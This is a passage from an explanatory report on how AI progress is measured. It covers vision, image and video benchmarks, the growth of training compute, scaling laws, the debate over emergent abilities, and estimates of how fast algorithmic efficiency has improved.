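OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model with no special training for this test, gained much more from the label correction, rising from 72.5% to 77.6%. The correction closed over a quarter of its 19-point gap with EVA-02.

The new labels aren't definitive either, because the annotators weren't wildlife experts and could see models' suggestions while they worked. In an earlier trial on difficult photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted or partly adopted the model's answer about half the time. ImageNet can still separate weak classifiers from strong ones. But once models score around 90%, another percentage point may reflect better recognition or closer imitation of the labelling, and the score alone doesn't show which.

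#### Finding objects

Object detection is harder than labelling because the model must also locate each object. The usual benchmark is COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object categories. Scoring starts with the overlap between the model's box and the human annotator's, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If each box is 100 pixels square and the model's is 20 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 8,000 square pixels, the total is 12,000, and the overlap is 0.67.

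A detection counts as correct if the overlap exceeds a threshold. For each threshold and category, the scorers calculate average precision, which is high only if the model finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. They then average the results over all categories and ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. A detector that found every object and raised no false alarms, but drew every box a fifth of its width too far to the right, would pass four of the ten thresholds and score 40.

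Facebook's Mask R-CNN scored 39.8 in March 2017. Microsoft's Swin Transformer scored 58.7 in March 2021, and Co-DETR reached 66.0 in 2023. Meta reported 66.1 for DINOv3 in August 2025. As on ImageNet, gains have slowed, from 19 points in the first four years to almost nothing in the last two. Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because the strictest threshold requires a 95% overlap and two careful people won't draw exactly the same box.

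Those detectors are all specialised. General-purpose models learned to detect objects much later, but they have improved abruptly. In August 2026 the computer-vision company Roboflow tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and measured a detection score of 46.2, up from 13.8 for GPT-5.5. 钟's *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the test, described this in its headline as a tripling of the model's "visual ability".

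Only the detection score had doubled. According to the same report, accuracy at counting objects rose from 64.9% to 73%. Accuracy at transcribing text fell slightly, from 91.2% to 90.7%, and accuracy at extracting one item from a document, such as the date on an invoice, fell from 87.6% to 82.5%. A doubling time calculated from detection would therefore measure only the improvement of one skill that started out weak.

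### Answering questions about images

A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. In 2017 researchers mostly tested such systems on visual question answering (VQA), which asks questions about everyday photographs, such as "What colour is the bus?" Ten people answer each question. A model gets full credit if its answer matches at least three of theirs, and partial credit if it matches one or two.

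A system could pass the first version of the test, from 2015, without analyzing the photographs closely. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". A system that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would be right 87% of the time. They built a second version in which most questions come with two similar photographs that require different answers.

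On that version, the winner of the 2017 competition scored about 70%. Google's PaLI scored 84.3% in September 2022, and its successor PaLI-X scored 86.1% in May 2023. The shortfall from 100% halved roughly every five years, much like ImageNet error, and scores reached a similar limit. People score only about 81% because they often describe the same thing in different words, so a model that scores 86% has learned to predict the most popular answer.

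Researchers then moved to questions that require expertise. MMMU, from November 2023, has 11,500 university-level questions in 30 subjects, each with a picture such as a circuit diagram, a medical scan or a musical score. GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 that could take images, scored 56%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 88.2%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The best of the human experts who took the test scored 88.6%.

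The odds of a correct answer rose from 1.3 to 7.5 in the 29 months between the releases of those two models, doubling about every 11 months. The odds on MMLU, the text-only exam, doubled at the same rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The match may not be a coincidence, since MMMU tests knowledge and reasoning as well as vision. Without the pictures, a model still answers about a third of the questions correctly, which is better than guessing. A harder version, MMMU-Pro, removes questions that text-only models could answer and offers up to ten choices instead of four. GPT-4o scored 52% on it in 2024. In spring 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82%, one point ahead of Meta's Muse Spark, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The odds of a correct answer again doubled about every ten months, so the rate doesn't depend on questions that can be answered without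 the picture. But a model can still improve on MMMU-Pro by learning more medicine, without getting better at interpreting images.

Published leaderboards can lag well behind the models. On Video-MMMU, a benchmark of questions about educational videos, Stanford HAI listed a best score of 66% and concluded that no model had reached the human score of 74.4%. But Google had already reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a result missing from the leaderboard Stanford used.

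Newer tests come closer to professional work, and models still have room to improve on them. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has 161 questions about evidence in scientific images. Models can run code and zoom in on parts of an image, and they get credit for a question only if they answer it correctly in all three attempts. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, two questions ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Using these tools more often didn't reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, though Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often.

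Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) reports results on a Google DeepMind test in which models work through architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, then produce a report, spreadsheet or marked-up image. Another model grades each of the 200 tasks against about 70 expert-written criteria. On the harder criteria, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54%. The test is too new to show a trend.

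### Tests that people find easy

A model can score well on expert questions about images despite poor vision, because background knowledge is often enough to infer what a diagram is likely to show. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) introduced BlindTest to measure vision separately, using seven tasks with simple shapes, such as counting how often two lines cross or identifying the circled letter in a word. Four leading models at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counted line crossings correctly in 41% to 76% of cases. They counted separate circles well but had trouble when the circles overlapped, as in the Olympic logo.

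Those four models are now more than two years old, so their results don't show how well current models perform. Two later tests each have at least two sets of scores.

*ZeroBench* is a set of 100 hand-written visual puzzles that its creators selected because the models of early 2025 failed them. All 20 models in the first round got every question wrong on the first attempt. Among 26 newer models tested over the following year, the highest score was 19% counting questions answered correctly at least once in five attempts, and 6% counting only those answered correctly all five times. Most failures came from miscounting objects or missing details.

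The starting score is zero because of how the researchers chose the questions, so it exaggerates how little the early models could see. It also makes a doubling time impossible to calculate, because doubling zero gives zero. The gap between 6% and 19% is more informative, because it shows that in early 2026 even the best models could often work out an answer that they couldn't reproduce reliably.

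Clock reading has improved faster. ClockBench, which the researcher Alek Safar released in September 2025, has 720 questions about 180 analogue clock designs. The Decoder reported in *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models, at 13.3%, while people scored 89.1%. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, according to Stanford HAI.

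The models also made larger mistakes than people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes. For models it was between one and three hours, which suggests that they were confusing the hands. In an experiment described in Stanford's survey, researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at reading familiar designs, but not photographs of real clocks or dials with unusual hands. When a model mixed up the hour and minute hands, it also judged their direction less accurately.

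Progress on ClockBench was very uneven between developers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 8.9% on it, despite scoring 83.9% on MMMU, within five points of the best human expert. The best ClockBench score rose rapidly over time, but some of the strongest models of early 2026 still read few clocks correctly. All these scores predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they may understate what the newest models can do.

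### Generating images

Researchers can't mark a generated picture right or wrong, so for years they compared whole collections of pictures. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced the standard measure, the Fréchet inception distance or FID, in 2017. It uses an image classifier trained on ImageNet to turn each picture into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. It then compares the averages and the spread of those numbers for generated pictures with the same statistics for real ones:

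FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two sets of averages, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are tables of how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. With a single number per picture, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real pictures have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated ones have 5 and 2, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5. A score of zero means the two collections have the same averages and the same tables.

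Google DeepMind's BigGAN scored an FID of about 7 in 2018 for 256 by 256 pixel pictures of ImageNet categories. A design called the diffusion transformer scored 2.27 in December 2022, and the best systems of October 2025 scored 1.13. FID halved every 2.6 years between the first two results. However, FID is a squared distance, and the halving time would have been 5.3 years if researchers had reported the distance itself, as they equally well could have.

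The latest FID scores also no longer mean much. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave an FID of 1.78 for ImageNet's test photographs, measured against its training photographs. The best generators now score lower than that. By this measure their pictures resemble the training set more closely than other real photographs do, but that does not make them more realistic than photographs.

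FID also doesn't check whether a picture matches a user's typed request, and it relies on a classifier trained to name objects, which may overlook a hand with six fingers. Users clearly preferred pictures from Stability AI's SDXL model, released in 2023, to those from earlier versions, yet SDXL had a worse FID. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID and similar measures with human viewers' judgements and found that none tracked those judgements closely.

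Developers therefore turned to blind human votes. In an early example, the measured rate of progress depended heavily on the question. OpenAI asked people to compare DALL·E, from January 2021, with DALL·E 2, from April 2022. People preferred the newer model 88.8% of the time for realism and 71.7% of the time for matching the caption, which are odds of 7.9 to 1 and 2.5 to 1. Over those 15 months, the odds doubled every 5 months for realism and every 11 months for matching the caption.

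Public websites now collect such votes continuously and turn them into chess-style ratings, as they do for text. Charts of these ratings can be mislabeled. Stanford HAI's "Vision Arena" chart ranks chatbots by their answers to questions about pictures that users upload, with Gemini 3 Pro in front at about 1,285 points, but the institute presents it as a ranking of image generators.

### Generating video

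Size is the easiest aspect of generated video to measure. In July 2017, Tulyakov, Liu and colleagues published MoCoGAN, which generated clips of 16 frames at 64 by 64 pixels, less than a second of video at the size of a large icon. Google's Imagen Video, from October 2022, produced 128 frames at 1,280 by 768 pixels, or just over five seconds. The number of pixels per clip grew 1,920-fold in 63 months, or one doubling every 5.8 months.

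That figure is close to the six months in Nadella's speeches, and it has just as little to do with quality. A minute of grey static in high definition would extend the trend. Clip length hasn't grown steadily since, either. In February 2024 OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute from its Sora model. Google's Veo 3, from May 2025, made clips of eight seconds. By pixel count alone that was a step backwards, but Veo 3 added matching speech and sound effects.

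VBench-2.0 is designed to measure whether generated video is believable. It scores clips on criteria such as whether human bodies keep their shape, objects obey physics and the action follows the request. In early 2026 Veo 3 led with 66.7%, and the next model scored 62.7%. Even well-established systems had trouble with complicated stories and with keeping objects consistent from moment to moment. Much of the scoring depends on other AI models, so weaknesses in their vision can affect the scores.

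Video generators have also picked up some abilities that their developers didn't train them for. Stanford HAI describes a Google DeepMind study of more than 18,000 clips. Researchers gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, then checked whether the video it made solved a problem. Veo 3 could trace the outlines of objects, show which ones would float and find its way through some mazes. It did better than its predecessor on all seven tasks the researchers scored numerically, though specialised programs still beat it on most of them.

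The MMGR benchmark is stricter, requiring every intermediate frame to be a valid step towards the solution. Video models did best on everyday physics and poorly on Sudoku, abstract pattern puzzles and mathematics, according to 杨's *研究人员提出MMGR基准，用以测试多模态模型的推理能力* (2026), a Chinese news report from October. A video of a Sudoku grid filling up can look smooth even though the numbers break the rules.

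## How fast has training compute grown, and how much performance does it buy?

Much of the progress in both fields came from training bigger models on more data, which takes more computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of language models' improvement over the previous decade. Training compute has doubled roughly every five to six months since 2010, but each doubling lowers a language model's prediction error by only a few per cent.

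### Estimates of the doubling time

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018), gave the first widely quoted estimate, which was that the compute used for the most demanding systems had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems going back to 1952 and found slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the latest figure.

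| Source | Period | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010 to 2022 | 98 milestone systems | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2015 to 2022 | 16 exceptionally large systems | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 2010 to 2024 | models among the ten largest at release | 5.0 months |
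| Epoch AI | since 2020 | language models among the five largest | 5.2 months |

The last row corresponds to fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6.0 months.

The first two rows differ mostly because they cover different periods. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years OpenAI had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. Growth was unusually fast in those years and slower afterwards.

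The trend also depends on which models are included. Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that used a lot of compute for their time, so they left out the original transformer, which they listed among results that needed only modest amounts. Sevilla and colleagues included any system that advanced its field and was notable in some way, for example by having more than 1,000 citations.

Ordinary measurement error makes less difference. OpenAI's trend starts with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. For its training, OpenAI counted 1.2 million images, 90 passes through them and 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Multiplying by two operations per step, and by three because training also runs backwards through the network, gives almost 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A second estimate, based on the number of chips and the days they ran, came within 10% of that. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to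 within a factor of two or three. If the estimate for the last system in the trend were off by a factor of three, the doubling time would change from 3.4 months to 3.1 or 3.7.

Two Go-playing systems that DeepMind built in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have distorted several estimates of compute growth. In 2021 Lyzhov calculated that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that growth had stalled. Sevilla and colleagues instead proposed that a separate, slower trend of very large systems had begun with AlphaGo, though they had picked those systems by eye before choosing a threshold to match. Epoch AI later left out both Go systems because most of their compute had gone into simulating games. Excluding them shortened the estimated doubling time for the largest models' compute after 2018 from 7.0 months to 5.8 months.

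Epoch AI's database now puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a two-hundredth of what OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies. By that estimate, GPT-3 used nearly 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so there was no stall between them. The case for a separate trend among large systems also looks weaker. OpenAI's fast growth rate holds up better, at least up to 2016, since compute still doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to the translation system GNMT.

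Over the whole period since 2010, training compute has doubled roughly every five to six months, mostly because spending has grown. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate.

### Language and vision

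Sevilla and colleagues also calculated separate rates for language and vision models. From 2009 to 2022, training compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models (95% interval 4.1 to 6.2) and every 6.0 months for vision models (95% interval 5.1 to 7.4). The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

Training compute for language models grew faster after the transformer appeared. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models rose 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, or a doubling every 3.7 months. These models initially used far less compute than the largest AI systems and were catching up. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out.

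Training compute grew more slowly for vision models than for language models. In late 2019 the largest models in the two fields used similar amounts, according to Epoch AI. Google's language model T5 used 3.3 × 10²² operations, and its image classifier Noisy Student used 2.6 × 10²². In February 2023 Google's image-recognition model ViT-22B used 1.9 × 10²³, less than GPT-3 had used almost three years earlier. Between Noisy Student and ViT-22B, compute doubled only every 14 months, though that rate is based on just two models. Record scores on ImageNet also rose very little in those years. Slower growth in compute may have contributed, but errors in the ImageNet labels would have limited scores anyway.

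Since about 2023, most of the largest models have handled both text and images. The same training run produces both abilities, so their vision has no separate compute figure.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described scaling laws that link a language model's prediction error to its training resources. The error is the logarithm of perplexity, or equivalently the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a text. For compute, the formula is:

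L = (C / c)^−α

Here L is the error, C is the training compute, c is a constant that depends on the text and the type of model, and α sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows. Formulas of the same form, with different constants, describe how the error falls as developers add training data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05 for compute, so doubling the compute multiplies the error by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. Halving the error takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. If compute doubles every six months, that takes ten years.

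xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 1,600 times as many as GPT-3 used five years earlier. An increase of that size lowers the error by 31%, according to the formula.

Progress looks faster when expressed as perplexity. Halving the error of a model with a perplexity of 20 lowers its perplexity to 4.5. Going from 20 to 10 takes 7.6 doublings of compute, or just under four years if compute doubles every six months. But perplexity on the Penn Treebank and WikiText halved about every two years between 2017 and 2022, probably partly because language models' compute was doubling faster than every six months and developers were also finding better methods.

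The simple formula can't hold indefinitely, because perplexity has a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues, who put it at about 5.4 for their training text, used a formula that includes it:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The constants A, B, a and b set how much the limits on parameters and data each add to the error. The formula has separate terms for parameters and data because too little of either raises the error. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text, and a very large model trained on too little text gets little benefit from much of its size.

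A perplexity of 5.4 corresponds to an error of 1.69, which is the floor. If a model has reached an error of 2.0 on that text, no amount of compute can halve it, because 1.0 is below the floor. If one more doubling of compute cut the total error by 3.4%, it would fall to 1.93, and the avoidable part would fall by more than a fifth, from 0.31 to 0.24. So the ten-year figure shows how slowly total error responds to compute, but it isn't a forecast, and we can infer little from it about how useful the model becomes.

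### Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

Error falls smoothly, but scores on particular tasks sometimes jump. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives an example in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on a benchmark, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

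Part of that jump comes from the uneven gaps in size between the models. The second is about twice the size of the first, but the third is more than 13 times the size of the second. The odds of a correct answer rose more per doubling of model size between the first two models than between the last two.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method produces many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The table shows the effect of repeatedly halving the error on the answer's tokens.

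| Error per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 0.2 |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and the second might too. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly in the third model, although the number of wrong tokens had been falling all along. Doubling times calculated from all-or-nothing scores are just as misleading, because the first halving of the error raises the score 55-fold, which is nearly six doublings, while the last raises it by only 28%.

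Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, the improvement was smooth. When they kept the original scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

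Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks on which other researchers had reported sudden abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. Under the second rule, a model choosing between two options can go from zero to full marks when its probability for the right one rises from 49% to 51%. The 92% figure is informative because BIG-Bench often scores the same task by several rules. For Google's LaMDA models, sudden gains in multiple-choice scores disappeared when Schaeffer's team based the score on the probabilities instead.

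They knew of no reports of such jumps in computer vision, so they set out to create some. By choosing a strict enough scoring rule, they made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, including reconstructing small photographs.

Scoring may not explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the tokens of an answer aren't really independent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that some discontinuities remain even with smooth measures. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two separate groups instead of clustering around an average.

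The jump is still real for users in practice, because many tasks require a completely correct answer. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right person, and a program with one misplaced character may not run. A model that gets four digits out of five right is closer to being useful than one that gets two right, but neither can be trusted to make the payment.

Both sides can be right, because a change that suddenly matters to users may still be predictable. To predict it, researchers would have to track the error on the task itself, because a model's average error on ordinary text could fall by the expected 3.4% per doubling without showing which tasks were about to become reliable.

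## How quickly has the compute or money needed for a given performance halved?

Developers can improve a model by using more compute or by finding better methods. Researchers measure the effect of better methods, which they call algorithmic progress, by working out how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older model's score. The main estimates are that the compute needed for a given score has halved every nine to 16 months in image recognition and every eight months in language, with wide margins of error. The price of a given level of performance has fallen faster, partly because chips became cheaper and companies competed harder.

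### Image recognition

The most direct method is to train old and new designs and count the operations each one needs to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with about 15 ImageNet classifiers. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of the 2012 classifier AlexNet. By 2019, Google's EfficientNet could reach that score with 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which they converted to a halving every 16 months.

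EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs than AlexNet, and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design from 2014, used 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes, so it used about a quarter of AlexNet's total compute.

The 44-fold figure depends partly on how the models were trained. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and the other 28 added only 0.3 points. If its designers had stopped at 62, the reduction would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 18 months. Hernandez and Brown also gave every model except AlexNet a smoother schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training. This often made a model two to four times more efficient at reaching the target but hardly affected its final accuracy.

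The rate was almost the same for a harder target. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a 2015 classifier that scored 92.9%, fell tenfold in four years, or by half every 17 months. In machine translation, the compute needed halved faster, about every six months, based on the original transformer matching a 2014 system with 61 times less compute. However, that rate comes from only those two systems.

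Halving the compute needed for a fixed score is like doubling the compute budget. Researchers therefore also describe algorithmic progress as growth in effective compute, which is the compute a developer would need with old methods to match a new model. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They got this by multiplying OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in actual compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and called the estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper.

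Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, didn't retrain anything. They fitted a formula to the published results of about a hundred ImageNet classifiers, treating accuracy as the product of two logistic curves, one for compute and one for data. The position on the compute curve is:

a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(compute)

Here c measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how much a later date helps when compute stays the same. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every ln 2 × c / b years. In the best fit, b is 0.159 and c is 0.154, which gives 0.67 years, or eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

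That interval is very wide. Over five years, the compute needed falls about fivefold if it halves every 25 months, and more than 30,000-fold if it halves every four months.

The formula also gives a separate halving time for each level of accuracy.

| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time of the compute needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
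| 88% | 0.7 months |

The last row implies that the compute needed to reach 88% halved every three weeks. Older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach that score, so almost any newer method seems to need vastly less. Mistakes in ImageNet's labels also make scores that high hard to interpret.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggested that Hernandez and Brown had found slower progress partly because AlexNet's score was easy to reach. Their own table doesn't support this. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%, and at that level their formula gives a halving time of between seven and eight months, about half the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. They also suggested that retrained models benefit from newer software, but faster software shortens training without changing the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted. However, Hernandez and Brown's retrained AlexNet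 had better starting values than the original, so they may have understated the saving. The difference may also be chance, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the improvement came from methods and how much from scale. The split depends on which factor they change first in the formula, so they averaged over every order. Better methods accounted for 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a 2016 design, but 25% between ResNeXt-101 and Google's later BiT-L. Epoch AI summarises the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% methods and 10% data.

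Training time has fallen much faster than the number of operations. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* noted that training an ImageNet classifier on rented cloud machines took about three hours in October 2017 and 88 seconds in July 2019. That is a 123-fold fall in 21 months, or a halving every three months. Much of it could have come from using more machines at once, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations or the cost. The two times also aren't strictly comparable, because the 2017 entry had to reach a top-5 accuracy of 93% and the 2019 entry had a top-1 target.

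Cost also fell quickly, even though spreading the work over more machines doesn't by itself reduce it. The first entry in the same competition took 13 days and $2,323 to reach 93% accuracy, and by September 2018 another entry did so for about $12. Better methods can explain only a small part of this 190-fold fall, since Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed for about the same accuracy fell tenfold over four years. The rest came from better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware, and the slow first entry exaggerated the trend.

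### Language

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied a similar approach to text. They collected perplexity scores on the Penn Treebank and WikiText for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 of these they also knew the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. In the main analysis they used at most three models per paper, so that a single team's results wouldn't count too heavily.

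They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which a model's error falls as its parameters (N) and training data (D) grow. They then replaced both quantities with "effective" ones that also grow with time:

N_eff = N × e^(g × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a fixed reference year. The fit estimates g and h, the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. If g were 0.2, a model with 100 million parameters would perform like one from two years earlier with about 150 million.

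Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If T_N and T_D are the doubling times of effective parameters and effective data, the doubling time of effective compute is:

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its score from the others. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. When they pooled the ten best versions, the median was 7.8 months and the interval was wider, at 1.5 to 17.6 months.

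They extrapolated this rate to a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2014 and 2023, or about 14 doublings from better methods. Actual compute grew about a million-fold, or 20 doublings. When they averaged over every order of counting the two contributions, as in the vision study, scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and methods for 5% to 40%. The share from methods depends on the models compared. It was 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 one, but only 7% between an early transformer language model and GPT-3.

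The transformer improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute would have (95% interval: 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Epoch AI estimates that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data contributed another 8 to 16 months of progress.

The eight-month estimate later became less certain. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The version Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, kept the estimate but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% one, so the uncertainty grew by more than the difference between the two ranges.

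| Halving time | Position in the estimates | Saving in one year | Saving in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | low end, NeurIPS version | 64-fold | a billion-fold |
| 5 months | low end, preprint | 5.3-fold | 4,100-fold |
| 8 months | central estimate | 2.8-fold | 180-fold |
| 14 months | high end, preprint | 1.8-fold | 20-fold |
| 22 months | high end, NeurIPS version | 1.5-fold | 7-fold |

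The shortest halving time in the interval implies a billion-fold saving in five years, which isn't believable, so the data alone put only a weak limit on how fast methods could have improved. The longest, 22 months, is barely shorter than the two years usually quoted for Moore's law, although both versions of the paper describe algorithmic progress as substantially faster. Eight months is the best single estimate from this data, but it should always be reported with its interval.

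Part of the difficulty is that newer language models are usually bigger too. If every model from 2020 has both better methods and more compute than every model from 2016, researchers can't easily use the formula to determine which of the two lowered perplexity.

### Do the savings depend on scale?

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small model as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. Most individual improvements, such as a different way of encoding word order, saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer, reduced compute 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold. Adding other researchers'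 estimates for better data and a few further methods raised the total to only 76-fold. A saving of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023 means that the compute needed by small models halved no faster than once every 20 months.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading recurrent design before 2017, grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 budgets of about 10²² operations and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. They attributed a further 3.7-fold reduction to balancing model size and data better, and 2.6-fold to improvements that work equally well at any scale. The combined reduction is about 3,400-fold, or a halving every 11 months.

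Two changes account for 88% of that saving, measured in doublings. Developers made each change once, and its value grew as they trained bigger models with more compute.

The measured rate therefore depends on the method used for comparison. Suppose developers stop inventing methods and only train larger and larger transformers of one modern type. These models' efficiency would seem to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it would stay at twice that of a plain transformer.

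In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used these results to question what the published rates include. He estimated that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning method had improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He separately listed better training data, software tuned to particular chips, and methods for handling long texts.

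Byrnes was also sceptical of a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. He suspected that some gains had been counted twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, until its engineers get it back to 60%. Counting that repair as a 1.5-fold gain in methods, on top of the growth in chips, would count part of the new hardware twice. Byrnes stressed that he had never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

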